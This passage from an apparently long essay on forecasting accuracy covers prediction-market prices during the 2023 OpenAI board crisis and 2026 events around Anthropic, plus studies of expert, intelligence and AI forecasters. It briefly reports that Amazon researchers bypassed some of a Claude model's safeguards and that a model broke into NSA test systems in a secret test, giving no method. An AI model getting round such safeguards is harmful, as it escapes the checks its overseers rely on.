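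| US time | Market | Chance that Altman returns | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday night, after news of Shear's appointment | Polymarket | 10% | 0.81 |
| Monday, around midday | Polymarket | 18% | 0.67 |
| Monday afternoon | Polymarket | 48–53% | 0.22–0.27 |
| Monday night | Polymarket | 55% | 0.20 |
| Tuesday morning | Kalshi | 60% | 0.16 |
| Tuesday afternoon, peak | Kalshi | 88% | 0.01 |
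| Tuesday, last price before the announcement | Kalshi | 76% | 0.06 |

The 18% price is the hardest to defend. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) had reported the 500 signatures and Sutskever's change of sides by 11:39 that morning, New York time. If CoinDesk's "mid-day" was also New York time, traders had most of the decisive news and still thought Altman's return unlikely. The price reached 50% within hours, so the delay was even shorter than Polymarket's day-long delay after the fall of Aleppo.

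Struct lists only 225 traders and $367,000 over the life of the contract, and one account held a position worth about $45,000.

On Monday night, traders in a second Polymarket contract gave Shear a 68% chance of still being chief executive at the end of the week. The contract that gave Altman a 55% chance of returning ran until the end of December, so both prices could be right, but only if there was at least a 0.68 + 0.55 − 1 = 23% chance that Shear would last the week and Altman would come back later. Traders seem to have expected the fight to last longer than it did.

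Kalshi's contract isn't directly comparable. According to Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?*, traders were betting on who would be the next permanent chief executive, and Altman had more than a year to return. Kalshi wrote afterwards that its traders had treated his return as "a foregone conclusion", but they had given it a 60% chance.

Shontell did better than Polymarket on Monday morning, though she gave no probability. She argued that the crisis probably wasn't over because too many people would lose money if it ended there. Venture capitalists could lose their whole investment, and employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. She then considered who could reverse the decision and named D'Angelo as the board member most likely to change sides next. Her only clear mistake was to allow "weeks or months" for a resolution that took two days.

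The reporters Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy had also made a conditional forecast on Saturday, in *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go*. They were right about three of the four board members who had dismissed Altman, but D'Angelo stayed.

### Who the regime was

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, so its action was not a coup. The revolt came from the staff. If the regime is whoever formally holds power, it was the board, and it fell within five days. But the employees' behaviour suggests that they regarded Altman and his senior colleagues as running OpenAI. On that view, the regime survived an attempt to remove its leader, as Gorbachev's briefly did in 1991.

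The outcome is unclear even under the seven-day rule for coups. On the fifth day, Altman had an agreement to return, but he was not formally reinstated until 29 November, twelve days after his dismissal (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*).

*Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), a column on prediction markets, suggested that the board members wanted to stop Altman from taking control of the board. They succeeded at first, since he returned without a board seat and agreed to an investigation. It was therefore reasonable in December 2023 to think the board hadn't lost completely. That view is much weaker now, because the investigation concluded in March 2024 that his conduct didn't require his removal, and he rejoined the board.

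Sutskever's defection was the most dramatic, but the other three board members could still outvote him. Murati's came earlier and probably did more practical damage, because the board lost the person it had chosen to run the company. Microsoft's offer may have mattered most. OpenAI employees who signed the letter could expect a job with Altman at Microsoft, whereas an officer who joins a failing coup may be shot. The offer lowered everyone's threshold for signing at once, and the running count of signatures then showed each employee how many colleagues had joined.

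Nadella later testified that he had been "very worried that the employees were all going to leave en masse", as quoted in The American Bazaar. His own offer had made leaving much easier. That made the letter ambiguous evidence of loyalty, as did the financial reason that employees with shares to sell had to want Altman back. Their motives mattered less for forecasting the outcome. A company can't force its staff to stay, so a credible threat by 97% of them to leave was very strong evidence that the board would have to give way.

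Sutskever misjudged how OpenAI's employees would react to Altman's removal, although he had considered it for at least a year. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony that he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. He had written a 52-page document for the outside board members about what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", and had waited to act until several departures left the board without a majority friendly to Altman.

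He said he changed sides because otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to CTech. He gave this explanation years later, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, when he owned about $7 billion of the company. He denied having worried about his shares at the time. His explanation is plausible anyway, because by Monday any chief executive other than Altman might have had almost no staff left to lead.

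The board could also consider merging with a rival, an option few juntas have. Sutskever confirmed that its remaining members discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The talks were brief and did not lead to a deal.

### The departures of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company, calling its culture "broken".

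On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and say the company put its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

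Only Coxon and Robinson chose to leave, so "defection" fits them better than it fits the three researchers who were dismissed. A dismissal resembles a purge, which removes critics but doesn't show how many others agree with them. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. If so, outsiders will now find it harder to judge how discontented OpenAI's staff are, which is the problem of hidden opposition that Kuran described.

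The people who left made predictions about AI and about safety at the companies, but they didn't forecast that either chief executive would fall. The nearest market price is from May, when Orrery's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?* (2026) showed a 23% chance on Polymarket that Altman would leave by the end of the year. That price was unrelated to the autumn departures. It had risen six points in a week during the trial of an unsuccessful lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted the court to remove Altman. Only about $12 had been traded in the previous day, so one small bet could have moved the price.

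In late November Altman still ran OpenAI and Dario Amodei still ran Anthropic. OpenAI had responded to Robinson's criticism by saying it was strengthening its controls. On 9 November both companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines. Eight other companies and six countries also signed, so the departures are unlikely to have been the main reason OpenAI and Anthropic did.

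The 2026 departures differed from the 2023 revolt mostly in numbers and aims. The four people who left or lost their jobs at OpenAI in 2026 made up less than 0.1% of its roughly 4,500 employees. In 2023 nearly all the staff had backed one demand, which the board could meet in a day. Reversing a company's whole approach to safety takes much longer, and in 2026 no rival had offered to hire the entire staff.

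### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company sought limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The department had never applied this label to an American company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft are military contractors, and Anthropic relies on their data centres, so applying his words literally could have crippled the company.

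Anthropic's shares weren't publicly traded, but people could bet on its future value. Astral Codex Ten reported prices from Ventuals, a site with a contract designed to track Anthropic's value when it went public. The implied value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and returned to $550 billion within a day or two. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% and then rose to 83%.

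The first fall was about 14%, roughly what one would expect if traders briefly saw a one in six chance that Anthropic would lose 80% of its value. Given what Hegseth had announced, this wasn't an obvious overreaction. Then Anthropic explained that the law covered only work done under military contracts, and lawyers who commented seemed to agree. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also owned large stakes in Anthropic, which gave them a strong incentive to lobby for the narrower interpretation. Traders put the chance that the designation would survive in court at 28%.

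Astral Codex Ten concluded that the designation had not changed Anthropic's expected value. But the Polymarket price recovered only half its loss, so some traders probably still saw a risk. Traders were right not to panic. A federal judge temporarily blocked the designation, calling the government's move "Orwellian", and the government appealed. By June Anthropic had filed to go public at a valuation of roughly $965 billion. That valuation doesn't rule out considerable damage from the designation, because Anthropic's rapid growth could have hidden it.

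### The export order of June 2026

The second shock took two products off the market. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model with safeguards, alongside the more powerful Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model. In response, Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

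Amazon came closest to defecting. Its researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned US officials, according to Kalshi. He had reportedly tried to phone Amodei first but did not reach him. Amazon, an investor whose cooperation Anthropic depended on, had therefore helped to trigger the order, but nobody was trying to replace Amodei.

The table shows how traders priced the models' return. The first row comes from CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026), the Kalshi prices from Kalshi's own article, and the price for 24 June from Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026). The rest come from FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026).

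| Date in June | Contract | Price | Outcome | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Polymarket: ban on foreign use lifted by 30 June | 49% | Yes | 0.26 |
| About 17 | Kalshi: access restored before 1 July | 57% | No | 0.32 |
| About 17 | Kalshi: access restored before 17 July | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| 18 | Polymarket: Fable restored by 1 July | 73% | Yes | 0.07 |
| 23 | The same | 34% | Yes | 0.44 |
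| 24 | Polymarket: Fable restored by 30 June | 41% | No | 0.17 |
| 25 | Polymarket: Fable restored by 1 July | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, as it had promised in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The outcomes in the table follow the wording of each contract, so a single day separates several hits from misses.

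Polymarket's fall from 73% to 34% was partly due to the passing of time. With a constant daily risk, a 73% chance on 18 June would have dropped to about 55% by 23 June. The rest of the fall came from traders changing their minds. On 19 June President Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national-security threat, but the order stayed in force. Two days later a senator's account emerged of a secret test in which Mythos had broken into almost all of the National Security Agency's classified test systems within hours. Traders had reasons to become more pessimistic, even though this made their forecast less accurate.

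The record of these prices is also less reliable than the table suggests. FutureSearch describes a brief rise towards 51% on 25 June, but Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* shows the 1 July contract at 65% around 24 June, up 37 points in a day. The 41% price for the 30 June contract means very little because people had traded only about $40 of it.

FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting tools, published forecasts while the models were offline. On 23 June it gave Americans a 29% chance of regaining Fable by 1 July and a 50% chance by 9 July. It gave foreign customers only about a 5% chance by 1 July and expected them to wait until the spring of 2027. They regained access on the same day as the Americans, so the 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90.

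The company later said it did well on three of its four main predictions, which is a little generous. It counts the 9 July date as close, but that date was 16 days away on 23 June, and the models came back in eight days. It deserves credit for leaving the original forecast online and marking the foreign-access prediction as a clear miss.

FutureSearch had considered four explanations for the order, from a sincere mistake to political pressure, and concluded that Americans would regain access first under all of them. It treated this agreement as a useful check, but the forecasts all assumed that Anthropic could readmit Americans by checking nationality, while foreigners would have to wait for the government to lift the restriction or license their access. The government instead lifted the whole order at once, in return for a new safeguard that blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the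 time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

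## What larger samples of forecasts show

The crises in the previous sections are famous partly because somebody misjudged them, so they are poor evidence of how accurate forecasters usually are. If forecasters give each of 200 troubled regimes a 10% chance of falling within a year, and 20 fall, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But nearly everything historians write will be about the 20 regimes that fell, all of which the experts had expected to survive.

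To measure accuracy fairly, researchers have to choose which forecasts to count before they know the outcomes, and then count every forecast they chose. Since the 1980s they have collected well over 150,000 political forecasts this way, though very few were about coups.

### Experts against simple rules

Philip Tetlock, who asked Soviet specialists in 1988 about the Communist Party's future, collected experts' forecasts on many subjects for almost 20 years. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists gave him some 28,000 predictions (Gardner and Tetlock 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). For each question, the expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it (Collins, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of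 the 2005 book that reported the results).

On average, the experts did only slightly better than giving each outcome a one in three chance, and slightly worse than always predicting more of the same. Formal statistical models were more accurate than any of these. Knowing a subject well raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy. People who cite the study to mock experts tend to omit that the experts still did much better than a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates.

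For a ruler in trouble, predicting "more of the same" means predicting that he will stay in power. This is usually right, but it misses every collapse.

The experts' poor results were partly excusable. Collins cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that the questions were hard and had only a few plausible answers, which made random guessing look good. Many experts probably answered off the top of their heads. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) add in *Judging political judgment* that the results were worst for long-range forecasts, often five years or more ahead, by people with strong theories who didn't feel accountable. Such forecasts differ from predicting how a mutiny will end within days.

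Tetlock found that accuracy depended more on how experts thought than on their credentials. He called those who explained everything with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them "foxes". The foxes were more accurate. When an outcome surprised them, they also revised their beliefs more, by 59% of the amount their own earlier probabilities required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Both groups therefore revised too little, although they were revising general beliefs after an event was over, not a forecast during a crisis.

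The foxes, though, were more prone to overestimate the likelihood of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then had them judge many detailed scenarios separately. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158%, and 209% among the foxes. An analyst who spends the first night of a coup imagining different ways it could succeed may similarly overestimate the likelihood of each.

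### The tournament of 2011–2015

The forecasting tournament that produced the superforecasters used shorter deadlines. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions concerned events between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90%. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that the Good Judgment Project relied on volunteers because it had no statistical models for most of the questions.

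*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to look for reference classes and not to neglect base rates. In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best performers from the first year into five teams of superforecasters.

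The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions open for at least a month. The original scores run from 0 to 2, so they are halved here to match the 0-to-1 form.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

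Because the assignment was random, the benefits of training and teamwork are fairly certain. The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain, since they had both talent and talented teammates. Luck can't account for much of it, because lucky forecasters would have slipped back towards the average in the second year. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) reports that skill was surprisingly consistent among 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts. The more accurate participants tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

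Untrained people working alone were as accurate in the final week as superforecasters had been in the first week. Two forecasts of the same crisis are therefore comparable only if people made them at about the same time. In a coup, a few hours can make as much difference as those weeks did.

### How often leaders left office

Moore and colleagues' list of questions from the tournament's first three years includes 33 that asked whether or when a particular head of state or government would leave office. Judging by the closing dates, seven of the 33 ended with the leader's departure:

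- Silvio Berlusconi and Mario Monti, prime ministers of Italy
- Christian Wulff, president of Germany
- the prime ministers of Jordan, Pakistan and Tunisia
- Viktor Yanukovych, president of Ukraine

Only Yanukovych fled a revolt, 16 days after the organisers posted the question. The others resigned, lost their posts or reached the end of their terms.

Giving every leader a 0% chance of leaving would have scored 7/33, or 0.21. This is only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, because each of the seven misses added a full point to the total before averaging. Giving every leader a 10% chance would have scored 0.18. Giving each of them 21%, the actual rate, which nobody knew in advance, would have scored 0.17.

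The organisers picked leaders who seemed to be in some danger and asked about four of them twice, so the 21% is not a base rate for leaders in general. It is not a base rate for coups either, since most of the danger came from ordinary politics. The deadlines also affected the count. The question on Egypt's president, Mohammed Morsi, closed at the end of March 2013, and the army removed him that July. Two questions on Thailand's prime minister, Yingluck Shinawatra, closed on 30 April 2014, a week before a court removed her. Forecasters who thought either leader was in danger lost points because the removals came after the deadlines.

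### Canadian intelligence forecasts

According to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021), most intelligence agencies don't track how accurate their forecasts are. One exception was a division of the Canadian government that covered the Middle East and Africa. Its analysts gave most forecasts in their internal drafts a probability from 0/10 to 10/10, then removed the numbers before the reports went to ministers and officials.

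Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts from March 2005 to December 2011. The analysts gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Giving every event the average rate for the sample would have scored 0.24. The analysts were also too cautious, and changing every 75% to 90% and every 25% to 10% would have improved their calibration.

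This record is far better than that of Tetlock's experts, and it is fairly robust. Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were ambiguous. When they added these back with partial credit, the average score rose only to 0.090.

The main objection is that the questions may have been easy. Tetlock and Mellers pointed out that over half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, meaning the analysts were nearly certain and right. One forecast, for example, was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. It is also hard to tell afterwards how easy a question was. If Chinese and Japanese ships avoid a fatal clash this year, a forecast of peace will look easy, even though one nervous officer could have caused a clash.

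Mandel and Barnes (2018) analyzed 3,622 forecasts in a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, and found no evidence that easy topics explained the accuracy. Forecasts that the agency had presented as key judgments were as accurate as the others, so trivial forecasts did not inflate the average, though key judgments can be easy too. The 2014 study compares forecasts by difficulty, importance, time frame and the analyst's experience, but not by subject. Its period included the Arab uprisings of 2011, so the 6% of forecasts that missed may include some about Mubarak or Gaddafi, which the average would not show.

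Tetlock and Mellers also objected that the Brier score counts a missed war and a false alarm as equally bad, although governments don't. An analyst who was wrong only once, about a world war, would have an excellent score. The objection applies to their own tournament too.

### US reports against a prediction market

American analysts did worse in the most direct test. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded intelligence reports. The reports gave likelihoods in words, not numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each report implied. The researchers posted the same questions on a prediction market open only to people in the intelligence agencies.

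On average, the market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the outcome and the reports' were 0.416 away. The market's access to newer information doesn't seem to explain the gap, because its lead was largest on the questions that the researchers posted soonest after a report came out.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, doubted that the result was due to the crowd. He calculated Brier scores from the same data and included the five readers' own forecasts. The last row of the table is an estimate based on about 18 of the 99 events occurring.

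| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Reports, as the readers interpreted them | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |
| Always 0% | About 0.18 |

Individual readers were as accurate as the market before reading the report and slightly more accurate afterwards. Their estimates of what a report implied also tended to follow their own opinions, so the 0.252 partly reflects the readers' own views. Mandel concluded that the study neither confirmed nor ruled out an advantage for markets.

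The last row is more worrying than the dispute, because someone who ignored the reports and answered "no" to every question would have done about as well as the market and much better than the reports. Readers thought the reports gave 24 events a 60% to 80% chance, but only eight of them occurred. They thought the reports gave another 22 events a 40% to 60% chance, and two of those occurred. The American reports seemed to predict too much change, while the Canadian analysts had been too cautious.

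Part of the difference may come from how Stastny and Lehner turned prose into questions. In their invented example, a report warns of "widespread" violence, and the matching question requires at least 100 deaths within a week, including ten on each side. A warning can be sensible even if the violence stays below that level. The same problem affects anyone who scores a pundit's claim that a regime is "finished".

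Always answering "no" would also be useless to a government deciding which few of the 99 events to prepare for. The market did help, since all six events to which it gave more than an 80% chance occurred.

### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secret information?

A popular claim is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. It began with a leak to a Washington Post columnist, and members of the Good Judgment Project later repeated it in a paper. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the research consultancy Arb, traces the claim to that leak.

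The underlying study, by Goldstein and colleagues, compared the analysts' prediction market with several ways of combining the Good Judgment Project's forecasts. The best method was an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good track records and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. It was about 30% more accurate than the analysts' market. The researchers picked this method after seeing the results, but several others were almost as good. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts', and a plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse.

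The winning algorithm used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Arb at first described the winners as superforecasters too, but corrected this after a reader objected. A representative of the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters.

Goldstein's study is decent evidence that a good method of combining forecasts can make up for a lack of classified information. It doesn't show that talented amateurs know more than specialists. One commenter on Arb's post noted that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble, so the market may not have reflected expert opinion at all.

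### Models that rank countries

Statistical models estimate the risk to every government at once, without anyone having to notice a crisis first. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) built one with CIA funding and described it in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*. The model predicts changes of leader that break a country's own rules, through a coup, a revolt, an assassination or a resignation forced by protests. They counted 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014, about a third of them military coups.

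The method assumes that many countries aren't at risk. It estimates the chance π that a country is in the at-risk group, and the chance h that the leader of an at-risk country will fall in the coming month. The forecast is π × h. Slow-changing facts, such as wealth and the type of regime, help determine π, and fast-changing ones, such as a rise in protests, help determine h.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a country is at risk (π), and a country at risk has a 3% chance of a change each month (h). The forecast for the month is then 1.2%. If two years pass without a change, π falls to (0.4 × 0.48)/(0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6), or 24%, because a country at risk had only a 0.97²⁴ = 48% chance of getting through those years. The monthly forecast drops to 0.7%.

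Beger and colleagues fitted seven models of this kind, each on a different theme such as protest, internal conflict or finance, and combined them according to how well they had predicted past events. In May 2014 they published forecasts for April to September. The countries they rated at highest risk included Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand, where the army seized power two weeks after publication.

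One success in five is impressive for events this rare. With 45 changes in 168 countries over 157 months, a country's average risk was about 0.17% a month, so the chance of a change in at least one of five randomly picked countries over six months was about 5%. But Thailand was already in open crisis by May, so someone who followed the news carefully might have picked it too.

Because these events are rare, even a model that ranks countries very well gives low probabilities. About 3.4 changes occur in an average year. If 80% of them happen in the 17 countries that a model ranks most at risk, a tenth of the total, those countries have 2.7 changes a year between them, or a probability of only about 16% each. That is still about 36 times the risk in each of the other countries.

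These models, like the other signs that a country is coup-prone, are of little use once a coup has begun, because the attempt raises the leader's chance of falling that month from a fraction of a percent to roughly 50 percent.

### Prediction markets on whether and when

Prediction markets now cover far more events than any forecasting tournament. Hypermind, a company that runs such markets, reviewed 1,141 of its own from 2014 to 2026 and found that prices differed from the actual frequencies of events by less than one percentage point on average (Servan-Schreiber, 2026, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*). This is a self-assessment, and it measures calibration across the company's whole history, not political crises specifically.

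Polymarket reported in March 2025 that its prices a month before the outcome were on the right side of 50% in 90.4% of cases. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, point out that 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no contracts end in "no", so a high figure is easy to achieve. They instead checked Polymarket's earlier prices for 208 unscheduled events that did happen, such as military strikes and ceasefires.

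One day before the first news report, the market gave at least a 50% chance to only 56% of the events that had an open contract. It was right on all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates everyone knew. The median chance it gave a day ahead was 97% for talks and phone calls between leaders, but only 32% for strikes and ceasefires.

These figures have the same bias as a collection of famous surprises, because they include only events that happened. If 100 strikes each have a 20% chance, about 20 will occur, and a perfectly calibrated market will have priced all 20 below 50%. The 56% therefore shows that an event can happen the day after the market priced it low, but not that traders were badly calibrated.

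Fan and colleagues' more original finding concerns timing. Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines. A week before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, traders gave these chances:

| Deadline | Chance of a US strike by then |
| --- | --- |
| 28 February | 20% |
| 31 March | 63% |
| 31 December | 75% |

Traders thought a strike was likely that year, but if one came, they saw only a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) of it coming by the end of February. The day before the strike, the February contract had fallen to 7%.

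Across 282 such sets of deadlines, only about an eighth of the information in the prices was about when an event would happen, and the rest was about whether it would happen at all. The amount of timing information is uncertain because many of the contracts concerned the same few conflicts. Still, the pattern fits the Afghan forecasts of 2021, when US agencies correctly expected the Taliban to win but were badly wrong about the date.

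Forecasters can get more from these prices by combining all the deadlines. Fan and colleagues did this to estimate the chance of an event within the next seven days and got a Brier score of 0.033, compared with 0.062 when using only the contract with the nearest suitable deadline. The prices did contain useful warnings about the coming week, but the better method was only slightly more accurate than always forecasting 0%, which would have scored 0.039 because only 3.9% of the days in the sample were followed by an event within a week.

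The study excluded domestic politics, so it covers no coups. Traders may find coups even harder to time than air strikes, because plotters have to hide their plans from their own government.

### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems are now about as good at forecasting as the best people. In Metaculus's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September. No AI had won the contest before, which is open to people and machines.

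Much of the older evidence no longer shows how accurate the best available forecasts are. The 2013 comparisons between superforecasters and analysts, for example, don't show how either group would do against a good forecasting bot, or with help from one.

A tie on general questions doesn't show how well bots forecast the outcome of a mutiny. They can process every report within seconds and revise a forecast all night, but in the first hours many of those reports are false, and none reveals what a garrison commander who has stayed silent will do. Researchers also can't easily test the bots on Moscow in 1991 or Kabul in 2021, because their training data includes how those crises ended, so the tests will have to use new crises.

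### Niger, August 2026

A coup attempt in Niger is a small test case that nobody chose for its forecasts. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the country's military ruler, for several hours in the capital, Niamey. The defence ministry then said it had regained control. In *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes the alleged participants as junior officers and frontline soldiers, some from the south-west, where jihadists had inflicted heavy losses on the army.

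Signs of trouble had appeared in 2025, when soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over poor living conditions and shortages, then detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. A junior officer also confronted a member of the junta about how it was running the war. A forecaster could reasonably have raised their estimate of the chance of a coup attempt after these events, but would have had much less basis for predicting when it would come or whether it would succeed.

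Once the shooting began, the rebels' rank was probably the most useful fact. Officers outside the political elite succeeded in 29% of their attempts in Albrecht and colleagues' data. A forecast of 29% would have earned a Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But reports in the first hours about who was involved may have been unreliable, and Ben Hammou wrote after the attempt had failed.

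The same rule would have failed in Madagascar in October 2025, when a colonel took power. A forecast of 29% would have scored 0.50, so over the two cases the rule does worse than always forecasting 50%.

### Too few forecasts of coups in progress

None of these collections isolates forecasts made while a coup or mutiny was under way. In the tournament's first three years, only one question mentioned a coup. It concerned whether Iraq would have a coup or coup attempt before June 2012, and it opened when no coup was in progress. The Canadian and American studies don't report coups separately. The live forecasts from the Wagner mutiny come closest, but they cover a single event.

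A forecasting site could begin to fill this gap by opening the same question, such as whether the ruler will still hold office in seven days, within an hour of every reported attempt and timestamping each answer. With AI forecasters, this would take little human effort.

Telling a better forecaster from a worse one would still take a long time. Suppose one forecaster always says 50% and another uses Albrecht and colleagues' rates for elite and other officers, and that those rates are correct. If a third of attempts come from the elite, the second forecaster's Brier score will be better by about 0.05 on average, but the difference will have a standard deviation of about 0.20 across attempts. The average difference would reach twice its standard error after about (2 × 0.20/0.05)² = 64 attempts. Powell and Thyne's list grew by 34 attempts between 2010 and 2023, so at that pace the comparison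 would take more than 20 years.

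## Why forecasts swing in fast-moving crises

A forecast can rise and then fall back without being mistaken. Suppose a forecaster gives a revolt a 28% chance of success, raises that to 58% when the rebels advance unopposed, and cuts it to 2% when they turn round. Afterwards the 58% looks like panic, but it would have looked too low if the rebels had kept going and won. The figures resemble forecasts of the Wagner mutiny, where one Swift Centre forecaster started at 28% and the group peaked at 58% on a broader question, but nobody's forecasts followed exactly this path.

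### A test for too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test for overreaction that works even when nobody knows what the right forecast was. It compares two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast.
- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current forecast. It is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

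If a forecaster gives each piece of news the weight it deserves, the movement in their forecasts will on average equal the fall in their uncertainty. A forecaster who keeps changing their mind should therefore be learning something and becoming more certain.

When a forecast goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster can't predict the direction of his next change, because if he could, he would already have made it. So q equals p on average, and the average difference is zero. If movement consistently exceeds the fall in uncertainty, the forecasts tend to move back towards 50%.

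For the path of 28%, 58% and 2%:

- movement is (0.58 − 0.28)² + (0.02 − 0.58)² = 0.09 + 0.31 = 0.40
- the fall in uncertainty is 0.28 × 0.72 − 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18

The forecast moved more than twice as much as the test allows on average, but a single sequence of forecasts can exceed that average without any error. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of forecasting whether two fair coins will both land heads. If the first lands heads and the second tails, the correct forecast goes from 25% to 50% to 0%. Its movement is 0.31, although uncertainty fell by only 0.19. Two heads would produce the same movement, but either coin sequence that starts with tails produces 0.06, and the average over all four sequences is 0.19.

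Suppose that at dawn the rebels have a 40% chance of meeting no resistance, which would give them a 58% chance of winning, and a 60% chance of meeting some, which would leave them with an 8% chance. The correct forecast at dawn is then 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 28%. In about one in six such revolts (0.4 × 0.42 = 17%), a perfect forecaster would raise the forecast from 28% to 58% and the revolt would then fail.

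Only extraordinary swings in a single crisis would show that a forecaster is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of squared changes in the forecast probability. They prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of movement above 5, and they suspect that the true limit is closer to 1.3. Each jump between 20% and 80% adds 0.36, so it takes four to exceed even the lower limit.

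The test is much more useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 events in the 2011–2015 forecasting tournament. Movement was 20% too high, and 64% of the volunteers revised their forecasts too much. The same people tended to do so in both halves of the year, which suggests a habit. Random errors could also inflate movement, but they would explain the whole excess only if forecasts near 50% were off by about 13 points, which Augenblick and Rabin considered implausible.

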